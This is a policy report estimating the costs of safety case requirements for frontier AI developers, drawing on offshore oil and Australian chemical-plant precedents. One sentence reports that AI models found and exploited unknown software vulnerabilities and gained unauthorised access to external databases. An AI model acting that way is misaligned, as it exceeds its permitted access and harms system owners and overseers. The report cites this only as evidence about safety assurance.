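# What safety case requirements cost frontier AI developers, and how the burden depends on their risk management

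## What a safety case requires and which costs it adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. In nuclear power and offshore oil, the company that wants to run an installation writes the case, and a regulator has to approve it before operation begins. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have taken an interest in using safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. A safety case requirement would oblige those companies to produce such an argument before a major decision, such as releasing a model. The cost would differ between companies, mainly because some already do most of the work a safety case requires.

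Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the method to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance once meant following design rules for the product. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. Most practitioners think the method works, but Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that it does, and critics say it can give a false sense of assurance.

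### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model like those of 2024, using what they call an inability argument. In their sketch, the developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because it lacks the capabilities.

The scope defines the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, the system is a network with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use through an online interface, while an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The scope also includes how much improvement the developer has allowed for, such as a year of expected gains from better prompting. Once the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

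The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The arguments are the claims that link the evidence to that objective. In the sketch, the argument is that the risk is acceptable because the model crosses none of the red lines experts have identified, which are levels of skill (in hacking, say) that a model would need before it could do harm on that scale. The evidence supporting those claims consists of a report on how the developer looked for risks, a record of the expert consultation, the test results and test code, a report by outside red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of how far the model might improve after release. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be sound, even for near-term systems.

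Little of the work needed to produce that evidence is writing. The developer has to consult experts, build tests and pay red-teamers before it can assemble the argument.

A developer can also have many safety documents without having a safety case. Its safety framework is a company-wide policy for managing severe risks, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A system card is the report, including test results, that a developer publishes with a model. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably contain inability arguments already, but only implicitly, so the reader has to supply the steps. A checklist records which good practices the developer followed, but a developer could complete every item and still have a dangerous model. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the tests, thresholds and practices together show that the risk is acceptable. Besides showing that it followed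 its own framework, the developer must therefore justify the framework itself, for instance by explaining why a model below the framework's capability thresholds is safe to release.

As of December 2026, no American law in force appears to require safety cases by name from frontier developers. Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California's statute requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and that the federal bills that would go further have not passed. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to manage risk, and Buhl and colleagues describe two ways a regulator could check compliance with such a law: safety cases and specific rules.

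### Which developers pay for what

Buhl and colleagues say that safety cases add two kinds of cost. Risk management costs arise because a safety case presupposes "a reasonably high standard of risk management", so only developers below that standard bear them. All developers bear documentation costs, which come from keeping records and structuring them into an explicit argument. For example, a developer that has already tested its model for hacking ability must pay for writing up the method and explaining why the result matters, which are documentation costs. A developer that never ran the test must also pay for the test itself, which is a risk management cost.

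The claim is plausible, but Buhl and colleagues support it with reasoning rather than figures. Sixteen companies promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but signing that commitment is not enough to qualify for the exemption the paper describes. It covers only companies that already manage risk effectively and transparently, as they committed to do.

The standard a safety case must meet also changes as models become more capable. Developers have reasonably well-established tests for an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Once a model has that capability, its developer must argue instead that safeguards hold or that the model reliably refrains from harm, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting either claim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have found and exploited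 previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. An inability argument about hacking no longer seems available to the developers of such models, and a company that met the standard in 2024 may well need to do more to meet it now. Buhl and colleagues would probably reply that this expense belongs to safe deployment and not to the safety case, since nobody should release such a system without reasonable confidence in its safety. That is a fair ethical point, but whether the expense counts as a cost of the safety case depends on whether the company would have spent the money anyway.

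The alternative to requiring safety cases is a set of specific rules about which tests to run and which safeguards to install. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrating compliance with a rule is often cheaper for developers, and that rules bring more legal certainty. This cost advantage disappears if the regulator writes the rules badly and forces companies into inefficient or unnecessary practices, which is a real danger in a field where experts have little confidence about what works. For the regulator, rules are expensive to write and update but simple to enforce, while a safety case regime may be cheaper to set up but requires a bespoke review of every case. Safety cases also leave room for new methods and make the companies, which know most, responsible for finding them. However, they are harder for outsiders to scrutinise, and the result depends more on the regulator's judgement.

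Buhl and colleagues list conditions under which safety cases are preferable to rules, and two of them concern cost. The first is that the requirement covers few developers, which limits the total cost and makes prompt, thorough review more likely. They think this is likely for frontier AI because training is so expensive, though they are unsure it will last. The second is that those developers can absorb the cost, which they also think is likely, for the same reason. They conclude that the compliance costs "seem bearable". But gap-closing cost depends on expertise, which neither condition covers. A company with a vast stock of chips may employ very few people who know how to assess a catastrophic risk.

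### Review and delay

Buhl and colleagues discuss the review of safety cases at length, but as a problem for the reviewing institution, which needs expertise, secure storage, access to the model and perhaps salaries above the usual public scale. The developer can end up paying part of that expense. Under a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, AI companies could pay their outside evaluators if the payment does not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Advisers to California's governor have proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Neither proposal is law. In any such scheme, the company also pays its own staff to answer the reviewer's questions, an expense that does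 not appear on any invoice.

A company may have to wait while its safety case is reviewed. In the British offshore industry, if a revision to a safety case amounts to a material change, the operator must submit it for assessment and acceptance before the change takes effect, according to Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*. One alteration can therefore require new documentation and another review, and delay the change until the review is finished. Such a rule would burden an AI developer that modifies its models every few weeks far more than the owner of an offshore platform.

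Delay is the hardest cost to measure, because it can postpone income or eliminate it. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, addresses this problem for oil production. Oil that stays in the field while engineers work on a platform can still be extracted later, so the operator may not count it as lost production. It may count only interest on the deferred income and some extra operating costs. By contrast, an AI model's commercial life ends when a better model appears, so a two-month wait probably eliminates some of the income and defers the rest. HSE also expects an operator that claims lost production to show that it could not have done the work during planned downtime. Similarly, an AI developer can build the safety case during training, as Buhl and colleagues recommend, so that less remains to do when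 the model is ready.

Putting the pieces together gives the sum used from here on:

incremental cost = documentation + gap closing + review + delay

Buhl and colleagues name only the first two terms; this report adds the other two. The last term is partly lost income rather than spending, so a figure taken from a company's safety budget will omit it.

### Baseline, timing and denominator

The main difficulty is working out which costs are incremental. The baseline is what the developer would have spent on safety without the requirement, and only spending beyond it counts as a cost of the requirement. HSE applies the same principle in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the additional people, equipment and money that a measure uses.

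Suppose two developers face the same requirement, and the standard of risk management it assumes costs $20 million a year. Developer A already spends that much and spends it well, while Developer B spends $5 million. The costs in the table are invented, but the three denominators at the bottom are real.

| $ million in one year | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 5 |
| Documentation | 1 | 1 |
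| Gap closing | 0 | 15 |
| Review | 1 | 1 |
| Delay | 2 | 6 |
| **Incremental cost** | **4** | **23** |
| As a share of a $100 million training run | 4% | 23% |
| As a share of $500 million in revenue | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| As a share of $1 billion in research spending | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Both developers end up spending $22 million a year on risk management, documentation and review, but the rule added $2 million to one developer's spending and $17 million to the other's. Comparing only the totals would hide this difference in burden.

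Nobody can observe the baseline once a rule is in force, and the baseline can change. HSE also tells its inspectors that a company may drop a stricter standard it set for itself and follow the one the law accepts. An AI developer under competitive pressure might do the same. If Developer A would have halved its safety budget next year without the requirement, the requirement costs it $10 million more than the table shows, and the public gets $10 million more of risk management.

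The burden is the same for each developer across the lower rows, but the percentages vary tenfold because the denominators differ. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, put the capital cost of training one at around $100 million, and growing. The other two denominators are coverage thresholds in Anthropic's policy framework. It would apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Training cost is a sensible denominator for the cost of one model's safety case. Revenue is a better guide to whether the company can afford it, unless the company relies on investors' money, in which case total investment is better. The percentage can also fall without any saving. If training becomes ten times as expensive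 and the safety case costs the same, the percentage falls by 90%.

The cost figure also depends on which year is counted. Recruiting a team and building test infrastructure are largely one-off expenses, while salaries recur every year and documentation recurs with every model, because each safety case covers one system. After release, the developer should keep updating the case, at intervals or when something undermines it, such as a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards). If a requirement costs $10 million in its first year and $2 million in each of the next four, opponents of the rule can accurately quote the first figure and supporters the second. HSE annualises uneven costs by discounting each year's cost, adding up the results and dividing by the number of years. At the British Treasury's discount rate of 3.5%, the requirement in this example costs about $3.5 million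 a year.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law contains a well-known cost test, but it applies to measures that reduce risk and doesn't cap what a safety case may cost. Employers must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal settled the meaning in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

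HSE has no formula for cases between the extremes, only rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from the view that costs may reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant with a 25-year life, where an explosion with a yearly probability of one in 100,000 would kill 20 people and injure 340. Twenty deaths at £1,336,800 each (a 2003 value), multiplied by the probability and the years, come to £6,684. The injuries bring the total to £9,283. With a factor of ten, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

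The company weighs only safety measures in this way. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for HSE's inspectors of hazardous installations, describes the sacrifice as the one needed to implement additional measures to reduce risks. The cost of the paperwork is not included, and the checklist adds that nobody can use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against a statutory duty. Offshore, the safety case is such a duty. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define a current safety case as one that the competent authority has accepted, and operating without one is an offence punishable by a fine or imprisonment, as the barrister Richard Lissack explains. An operator therefore could not refuse to write a safety case because it would cost £200,000, though it could perhaps refuse a £200,000 device that costs too much for the risk it removes.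 Cost does have some influence on the document, since HSE wants more rigorous analysis where the risk is higher and accepts less where it is lower.

An AI law that borrowed the ALARP test would therefore limit only the safeguards part of the gap-closing cost. It would not limit the cost of documentation, review or the testing that supplies the evidence. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues suggests how large the difference could be. At HSE's 2003 value per death, a yearly chance of one in ten million of an event with 1,000 deaths is worth about £134 a year, and a factor of ten raises that to roughly £1,340. A developer whose model posed no more risk than that would have to spend almost nothing on further safeguards, but would still have to pay the experts, testers and red-teamers who could show that the risk was that low.

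## North Sea oil and gas: forecast costs compared with actual costs

Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas companies since 1993, and the government has twice asked those companies what new rules had cost them. Both times, the figure was towards the low end of the forecast or below its central figure. This is only somewhat encouraging for anyone forecasting the cost of a similar rule for AI, because both "actual" figures are themselves estimates.

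The requirement followed the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when oil or gas escaped on a large North Sea production platform and the explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in November 1990 that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should write a safety case and submit it to the regulator. In November 1992 the government made regulations requiring this, which took effect the following May. Companies had until 30 November 1993 to submit cases for installations already in use, and two more years to get them accepted.

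### The 1995 evaluation

The earlier of the two checks is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE wanted frank answers, so it hired researchers at Aberdeen University and let them choose the companies. They surveyed 16 oil and gas operators and five drilling rig owners, covering a range of sizes, nationalities and types of installation. Each company had several weeks to fill in a detailed cost questionnaire, which asked only for incremental spending, and the researchers went through the answers with a senior finance or safety manager. Nineteen of the 21 companies supplied usable figures.

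Those 19 reported spending about £1.02 billion on the safety case rules. The researchers scaled this up to cover the rest of the industry and converted it to 1995 prices, which gave an estimate of £1,189 million to £1,355 million up to the end of 1995. HSE's economists had forecast £1,228 million to £2,048 million for the same period. The midpoint of the estimate is about 22% below the midpoint of the forecast.

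However, HSE's economists made the forecast after the rules took effect. They took a cost-benefit analysis that they had revised in September 1994, more than a year after the rules began, and reworked it to match the period of the survey. By the end of 1994 the surveyed companies had already spent about two-thirds of the money. The "actual" figure is also partly an estimate, because HSE published it in 1995 and it includes £309 million that the companies had committed or expected to spend during that year.

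The comparison also depends on the choice of forecast. The Aberdeen researchers mention another HSE estimate, of £800 million to £1.6 billion for existing installations. Their own result is near the middle of that range, not at the bottom, although the two figures cover slightly different things.

Only six oil companies also counted the time of their managers and senior executives. The researchers thought the missing time was worth about £100 million, and HSE suggested attributing half of that to the safety case. Adding £50 million would not change the conclusion, but the omission shows how easily a company can overlook the cost of its own staff.

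### Preparing the case and fixing the platform

Most of the money went on steel and equipment. The researchers broke down the spending of the 19 companies by type, with a slightly lower total of £971 million:

| Spending, 1992 to 1995 | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing safety cases | 134.5 | 14% |
| Remedial work on installations | 779.6 | 80% |
| Extra internal costs (safety management, safety staff, training, work permits) | 56.7 | 6% |
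| Other | 0.3 | 0% |
| **Total** | **971.0** | **100%** |

Companies spent £202 million on temporary refuges, protected areas where crews can shelter from fire and smoke. This was the largest named item of remedial work. They also spent £121 million on moving or separating living quarters, £78 million on valves that cut off the flow of oil and gas in an emergency, and £70 million on gas detection.

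This is the best evidence so far for the distinction that Buhl and colleagues drew between documentation costs and risk management costs, and it suggests that risk management can cost several times as much as documentation. The match isn't exact, because preparing a safety case included assessing the installation's risks, often with hired specialists. The researchers counted that assessment as preparation, but for a company that had never made one, it filled a gap in risk management. If such assessments are counted as risk management instead, documentation alone made up less than 14% of the total cost.

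Preparing the safety cases was still expensive. The 19 companies spent £102 million on cases for existing installations. HSE received 216 such cases from the whole industry, and these companies submitted only some of them, so their average cost was more than £470,000 per case in the money of the time.

Preparation fell from half of the companies' spending in 1992 to under a tenth by 1994, because they had finished most of the writing and were rebuilding their platforms. Extrapolating from a survey in the first year would have led to the mistaken conclusion that a safety case requirement mainly imposes paperwork costs. An early survey of AI developers could lead to the same mistake.

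Some installations needed far more work than others. HSE looked at 13 safety cases that gave figures for risk before and after the planned improvements. The combined expected deaths on those installations fell from about four a year to 1.19, a reduction of roughly 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction, while the calculated risk on one small, normally unmanned installation did not change. These figures are the companies' own calculations, some of the measures had not yet been carried out, and HSE acknowledged that commercial plans also drove the rebuilding of the old platforms. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the cost of closing gaps falls mainly on those furthest below the standard.

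Neither the survey nor the forecast includes a figure for the cost of delay. The breakdown has no line for lost production, and the transitional period kept one kind of delay to a minimum by letting platforms go on producing while HSE read their safety cases. By the end of March 1995, 16 months after the deadline for submission, HSE had accepted 89 of the 216 cases. If the rules had required companies to stop production until acceptance, the lost income could have far exceeded everything in the table. The North Sea figures therefore provide no estimate of the cost that would probably worry developers most under an AI rule that made a new model wait for approval before release.

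### How much of the cost did the rule cause?

The companies told the researchers that it was very hard to say which spending the safety case regulations had caused. Between 1988 and 1992, before the rules took effect, the 19 companies had already spent £878 million on safety measures connected with the Piper Alpha disaster. More than half went on emergency shutdown valves, which separate regulations had required since 1989. The researchers excluded this earlier spending from the cost of the safety case. They estimated that the whole industry's spending connected with Piper Alpha and the inquiry was £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion, and attributed a little over half of it to the safety case rules.

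The division of costs depends on how the companies classified their own spending. A company that moved its crew's living quarters away from the gas equipment in 1994 may have done so because its safety case showed that it had to, or because 167 people had died on a similar platform. Probably both were true. In such a case, a researcher could not work out from the accounts how to divide the cost between the two reasons.

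If the companies would have done all the remedial work without the rule, out of fear of another disaster, then the rule caused only the preparation and internal costs, which come to £191 million for the 19 companies. If they would have done none of it, the rule caused the full £971 million. The true figure could lie anywhere in this fivefold range, which is much wider than the gap between forecast and actual costs that the evaluation set out to measure.

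The problem is worse when companies act before a rule is made. The companies spent £32 million on preparing safety cases in 1992, although the government did not make the regulations until that November. They had read Lord Cullen's report and expected the regulations to follow. Some in the industry complained to HSE that the regulations were getting credit for improvements companies had made on their own initiative. HSE replied, reasonably, that companies had probably made some of those improvements because they expected the regulations. An economist who counts costs only from the date a rule takes effect will treat such spending as part of the baseline, and so will understate what the rule cost.

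### Expertise and company size

The researchers interviewed 78 managers, including a few at contracting firms, and asked, among other things, what had shaped each company's safety management system (its procedures for identifying and controlling risk). Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their system. About seven of these had developed their system in response to the rules, and two had changed theirs. Ten of the other twelve companies named the Cullen Report as the main influence.

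The answers show that many companies needed to improve their risk management. The duty to prove to a regulator that their system was adequate led most of them either to review it or to create a formal one for the first time. The answers do not show that the nine companies had immature risk management and the twelve had mature risk management, because a company could have had a poor system in 1988 and rebuilt it after reading the Cullen Report. The regulations also came from that report, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

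Many companies also lacked the staff to do the analysis. They often hired outside contractors for only one part of the safety case, quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen and how many people they will kill. Managers mostly attributed this to a lack of expertise or resources. These oil companies could afford a new accommodation block, so their wealth had evidently not ensured that they had their own risk analysts. Many later brought the work back in-house, partly because their own specialists understood the operation better and would still be there to answer questions after submitting the report. Relying on contractors can also leave a company with a safety case that does not reflect how it manages risk, as the loss of a British military aircraft later showed.

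The evidence on how the burden varied with company size is thin, especially for smaller companies. Managers in companies of all sizes found the process too bureaucratic, especially those in smaller companies. But HSE published no breakdown of costs by size, and three smaller companies dropped out of the survey because their managers had no time for it. Safety cases are likely to be the greatest burden for companies whose managers have the least time to spare, so the survey probably missed some of the worst cases. The researchers recommended that later studies pay particular attention to smaller companies.

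Drilling companies complained instead that the rules dealt with the hazards of a large production platform rather than the hazards they faced. One manager objected to writing a separate safety case for each installation when some of the company's installations were identical in design. An AI developer that releases several sizes of the same model could easily make the same objection.

HSE's review of safety cases led mostly to changes in the documents. When its assessors had a serious concern, they sent the company a formal note, and by March 1995 they had sent 588. HSE examined the replies in a limited number of cases and found that about 10% of the notes led to a tangible safety improvement, 45% to a clearer explanation in the document, and 45% to additional information. These figures leave out whatever companies fixed before submission because they knew that HSE would check. HSE thought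 that this indirect effect might be larger, but couldn't measure it. The cost figures also leave out companies that withdrew their safety cases. The owner of one drilling rig did so after HSE questioned whether the risks were tolerable, and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

### What the 2005 revision changed

The 1992 regulations required a company to submit a new safety case every three years and provided for seven types of case. In 2005 the government replaced these with one "life-cycle" safety case, which a company keeps from the start of operations until it dismantles the installation. The company has to review it thoroughly every five years, and also submit any material changes.

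HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) gives the example of a typical production installation with a 25-year life, which could have needed 16 submissions under the old rules and needs six under the new ones. HSE concluded that the revision had reduced the burden and had given its own staff more time for inspections.

The revision clearly reduced the number of submissions, at least on this illustration. It is unclear whether it saved money, because HSE counted submissions rather than their cost. If each submission became 2.7 times as expensive, the saving would disappear. There is no evidence that costs rose that much, but safety cases did get longer, and a life-cycle case has to be kept up to date between submissions, which takes staff time that the count leaves out. The review also came fourteen years after the revision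 took effect, when newer regulations had replaced the 2005 rules for all existing installations, so HSE had to rely partly on an expert's desk study of the history.

### The 2015 regulations: £66 million forecast, £43 million estimated

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and caused the largest oil spill in American waters. The European Union responded with a directive on offshore safety, modelled largely on the British system, and Britain implemented it through new regulations in 2015. These kept everything in the 2005 rules and also required companies to cover major environmental accidents, have more of their critical equipment independently verified, and write a corporate policy on preventing major accidents.

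The government had forecast that moving 386 installations to the new rules would have a one-off cost of £66 million. HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* puts the actual cost at £43 million for 320 installations. The forecast was £23 million, or about 53%, too high.

Dividing cost by installations shows where the error came from. The forecast works out at about £171,000 per installation and the outcome at about £134,000. Sixty-six installations that never made the transition, at £171,000 each, account for £11.3 million of the error. The remaining 320 cost about £36,600 less than expected, which accounts for £11.7 million. So roughly half the error came from the count and half from the unit cost. (Pricing the missing installations at the lower actual cost instead would cut their share to about 39%.)

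The change in the number of installations accounts for £11 million of the forecast error. Oil and gas production in British waters had declined, and companies had taken installations out of service, so this part of the error is unrelated to the cost of each safety case.

The part due to unit cost is more interesting, and also shakier. HSE's best estimates for a production installation were as follows:

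| Requirement, £ thousand per production installation | Forecast | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency response arrangements | 20 | 20 |
| Independent verification | 68 | 45 |
| Corporate accident prevention policy | 15 | 11 |
| Safety and environmental management system | 9 | 11 |
| Revising the safety case | 30 | 30 |
| Informing staff | 35 | 23 |
| **Total (rounded by HSE)** | **180** | **140** |

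Nearly all the difference comes from independent verification and informing staff. Both new figures are HSE's estimates, not totals from invoices. For verification, six respondents gave figures, half above the forecast and half below. HSE judged that the true cost probably lay in the lower part of the original range and used the midpoint of that part. For informing staff, HSE acknowledged that it had little quantitative evidence for a new figure and again used a midpoint, £23,000. One of the largest companies had put its own cost at about £2,000.

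The survey's design may also have pulled the answers towards the forecast, because people who see a number first tend to stay close to it. HSE showed companies its original best estimate and asked whether it was about right, too high or too low. The industry's trade associations had recommended this form of question. Between five and fifteen respondents answered each question about individual requirements. When HSE asked production companies about the total, eight gave their own figure. Five of these figures were between £80,000 and £100,000, and the highest was £300,000.

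HSE forecast a total cost of £28 million to just over £100 million, and later estimated that the actual cost was £17 million to £68 million. Its best estimate of the actual cost, £43 million, is well within the forecast range. The forecast therefore seems to have been right but imprecise, and the later evidence is too imprecise to support a much stronger conclusion.

The baseline was a problem here too. One of the largest companies in the survey said that the forecast cost of revising a safety case was too low. HSE followed up, found that the company had included work unrelated to the new rules, and excluded its answer. First estimates from AI companies should get the same kind of follow-up, since even a large operator with decades of experience of safety cases can make this mistake.

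The companies' explanations of their costs are perhaps more useful than the totals. Work by a small in-house team cost less than work by consultants. Costs rose where a company paid lawyers to check its compliance, or started before HSE had published its guidance and had to guess what the regulator wanted. Several larger companies reported economies of scale because they could write a description of their management system for the first few installations and reuse it for the rest. Smaller companies tended to find this description long and slow to produce. Companies' figures for describing the management system ranged from £1,500 to £30,000 per installation. HSE considered the data too weak to support separate estimates for large and small companies, and one large company disagreed with the others, so the effect of size remains plausible but unproven.

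The 1995 estimate works out at about £5.5 million to £6.3 million for each of the 216 existing installations. The transition to the 2015 rules cost about £134,000 each, less than a fortieth of that even before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the later rules required much less. But by 2015 the companies also had their refuges, valves and management systems, so complying with a new rule mostly meant describing and checking what was already there. This history fits Buhl and colleagues' claim that a safety case costs little for a company that already manages risk well, though the industry had earlier paid over a billion pounds to get into that position.

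### Regulator charges and longer documents

Offshore companies pay for the time HSE and its partner agency spend assessing their safety cases. For the transition to the 2015 rules, the government forecast charges of £9,400 per installation, or £3.6 million in all. The actual charges were about £8,100 per installation and £2.6 million in all, or about 6% of the compliance cost. The figures for actual charges are more reliable than those for compliance costs because they come from billing records, although HSE had to separate the transition charges from those for other work.

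Assessments varied widely around the average. HSE's example assessment times run from 133 to 629 hours, and the most expensive reviews in the transition cost several tens of thousands of pounds. Assessors became quicker as they and the companies got used to the new requirements. Early in the transition, though, companies complained that inspectors disagreed about what a safety case should contain. The corporate accident prevention policy caused the most confusion, with some companies writing four pages and others more than twenty. The regulator's bill does not include the time companies spent reaching agreement with inspectors.

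The growing length of safety cases is probably the complaint that will matter most in the long run. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, reports that some now exceed 1,000 pages and that their size discourages workers from reading them. Fourteen companies and other industry respondents answered a question about unintended consequences of the main changes. Five said that the safety case had become harder to produce and took longer, while another five saw no unintended consequences. A smaller operator argued that the extra material took resources away from real safety improvements. However, 20 of the 21 who answered a broader question agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major accident risks, so respondents seem to want to keep the requirement but shorten the document.

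HSE promised better guidance but found no way to reduce the burden at that time, partly because the European directive fixed the new requirements. HSE also left the continuing cost of the 2015 rules for a later review, because companies had only just completed the transition. The £43 million therefore covers only the cost of moving to the new rules. It excludes continuing costs, such as maintaining a 1,000-page document, whereas the forecast of £14 million a year (in 2009 prices) included continuing costs.

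### What carries over to AI

The offshore industry's structure is reasonably similar to that of frontier AI. In its review of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, HSE noted that the rules affected few businesses, all fairly similar and none of them small. Seventy-two companies moved to the new rules. Frontier AI developers would be fewer still and, as Buhl and colleagues argued, probably able to bear the cost, so a regulator could follow up odd survey answers and recover its expenses without much harm to any developer. Frontier AI developers would probably face a shortage of risk analysts too.

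Offshore platforms are not comparable to frontier AI as a technology. A platform stays in place for decades, and the 13 installations in HSE's study of risk had started up between 1968 and 1993. Its owner can spread the cost of a safety case over many years of production and reuse most of the text. HSE expects six submissions from a platform in 25 years. An AI developer would make that many in 18 months if it released a new model every quarter and needed a case for each. Reusing material between successive models would lower the cost, but only where the old argument still holds.

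The number of safety cases would also be harder to forecast for AI. HSE knew which installations existed and looked only a few years ahead, but still overestimated their number by a fifth. The number of AI safety cases would depend on how many models developers release and how much a model has to change before it needs a new case. A small difference in the legal definition of such a change could double the total.

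The hazards also differ. In 1992 engineers knew that escaping gas could explode, and they could buy gas detectors, fireproof walls and shutdown valves to deal with it, so the surveyed companies could turn a safety case into a list of works and a budget. An AI developer that can no longer make an inability argument may have no equivalent products to buy, and might have to pay for research with an uncertain result, restrict who can use the model, or not release it. The North Sea ratio of nearly six pounds of remedial work for every pound of preparation should therefore not be used to forecast costs for AI. The corresponding cost could be smaller if there is little to buy, or much larger if the developer has to hold back a product.

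Finally, a disaster had already led offshore companies to spend hundreds of millions of pounds before the rules took effect. If an AI requirement came without such a disaster, developers would have spent less beforehand, and the rule itself would cause more of the spending that followed.

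## Chemical plants in Australia and New Zealand: costs for operators of different size and skill

In 2000, the Australian state of Victoria began to require safety cases from chemical sites, applying the same rule and deadline to multinational companies' refineries and small private warehouses. That makes Victoria a better place than the North Sea to see how the burden depends on an operator's skill. Operators with informal safety management had the most work to do and often needed longer reviews, but nobody measured what this cost them.

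The rule followed an explosion and fire at Esso's Longford gas plant on 25 September 1998, which killed two workers and left much of Victoria without gas for ten days. Deloitte Access Economics' *Regulatory Impact Statement for proposed Occupational Health and Safety Regulations 2017* (2016) puts the losses at A$1.6 billion, mostly claims from businesses. Employers already had a general duty to keep workplaces safe, and Australia had published a national standard for major hazards in 1996. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that the state also require safety cases.

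The regulations covered about 50 "major hazard facilities", which store or process large quantities of dangerous materials. These facilities included 21 chemical manufacturers, eight bulk terminals, seven warehouses and four refineries. Each operator had until 30 June 2002 to submit a safety case, and needed a licence to keep operating. Licences lasted up to five years.

### What weaker operators had to build

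Cooke and Sheers (2003), who both worked for the regulator, WorkSafe Victoria, describe the regime's first three years in *Safety Case Implementation*. During the first year, WorkSafe and the industry found that operators complied with safety requirements less well than the regime's planners had assumed. Many companies with good safety records were surprised by the gaps they found. Closing those gaps raised the cost, and by the end of the year a consultant reported that it was starting to exceed the forecast. Cooke and Sheers give no amounts, but unlike the North Sea forecasts, this one was too low, probably because the planners had overestimated how well operators already complied.

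Before writing the document, an operator had to identify what could go wrong, assess how serious it would be, choose controls, put them in place and monitor them. Operators identified most hazards in workshops, where shop-floor workers and engineers often disagreed about which hazards mattered. Some operators started by checking their equipment against engineering codes, then examined how their own site worked and found they needed new procedures. Others had to adapt a generic safety management system to their site.

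Some operators had to build much more of their safety systems than others. About half of the chemical manufacturers already had high standards and used the safety case exercise to try out their companies' latest safety techniques. Sites that only used chemicals, such as water treatment plants, had to set up systems so that safety no longer depended on a very experienced workforce. Warehouses had dealt with safety "by exception" and had to learn to manage it systematically. Warehouses whose owners also manufactured chemicals had much higher standards, which suggests that the owner's experience mattered more than the kind of site.

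After a year, WorkSafe judged that about 10% of the facilities needed little attention and 65% needed advice and normal monitoring. The other 25% were struggling, so WorkSafe spent more staff time on them and raised its concerns with more senior managers if progress did not improve. Most of the warehouses made slow progress. They had less formal business systems than other sites and competed too fiercely to share the work. WorkSafe and the trade associations offered various kinds of help, but none succeeded, and Cooke and Sheers concluded that the regulator should have been more assertive.

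Spending more could not immediately solve the shortage of specialists, because WorkSafe, the operators and the regulators of other states were all trying to hire the same few people. Cooke and Sheers thought the shortage would have crippled both regulators and operators if every Australian state had started requiring safety cases at the same time. A national rule for AI would probably require every developer to start at once.

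### What the regulator sent back

All 42 facilities still in the regime met the deadline. Others had left the regime by reducing their stocks of hazardous material, including a salvage company that decided recovering arsenic was not worth the expense of a safety case. As with the drilling rig withdrawn from British waters, a survey of the remaining operators would miss this cost.

WorkSafe had six months to assess each case. It soon realised that operators might not have enough time in that period to correct even simple failures, and the government changed the regulations to allow 12 months where necessary. Cooke and Sheers list 18 facilities that needed the longer period. Eleven of these, largely warehouses and gas sites, had what they call "industry sector performance issues". Those two sectors had only 12 facilities between them when the regime began. Two more facilities had systems below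 the industry standard, and one had poor safety performance. Only four had problems mainly with the document or the method of analysis. The labels are vague, but they suggest that weak safety management caused more of the long reviews than poor writing did.

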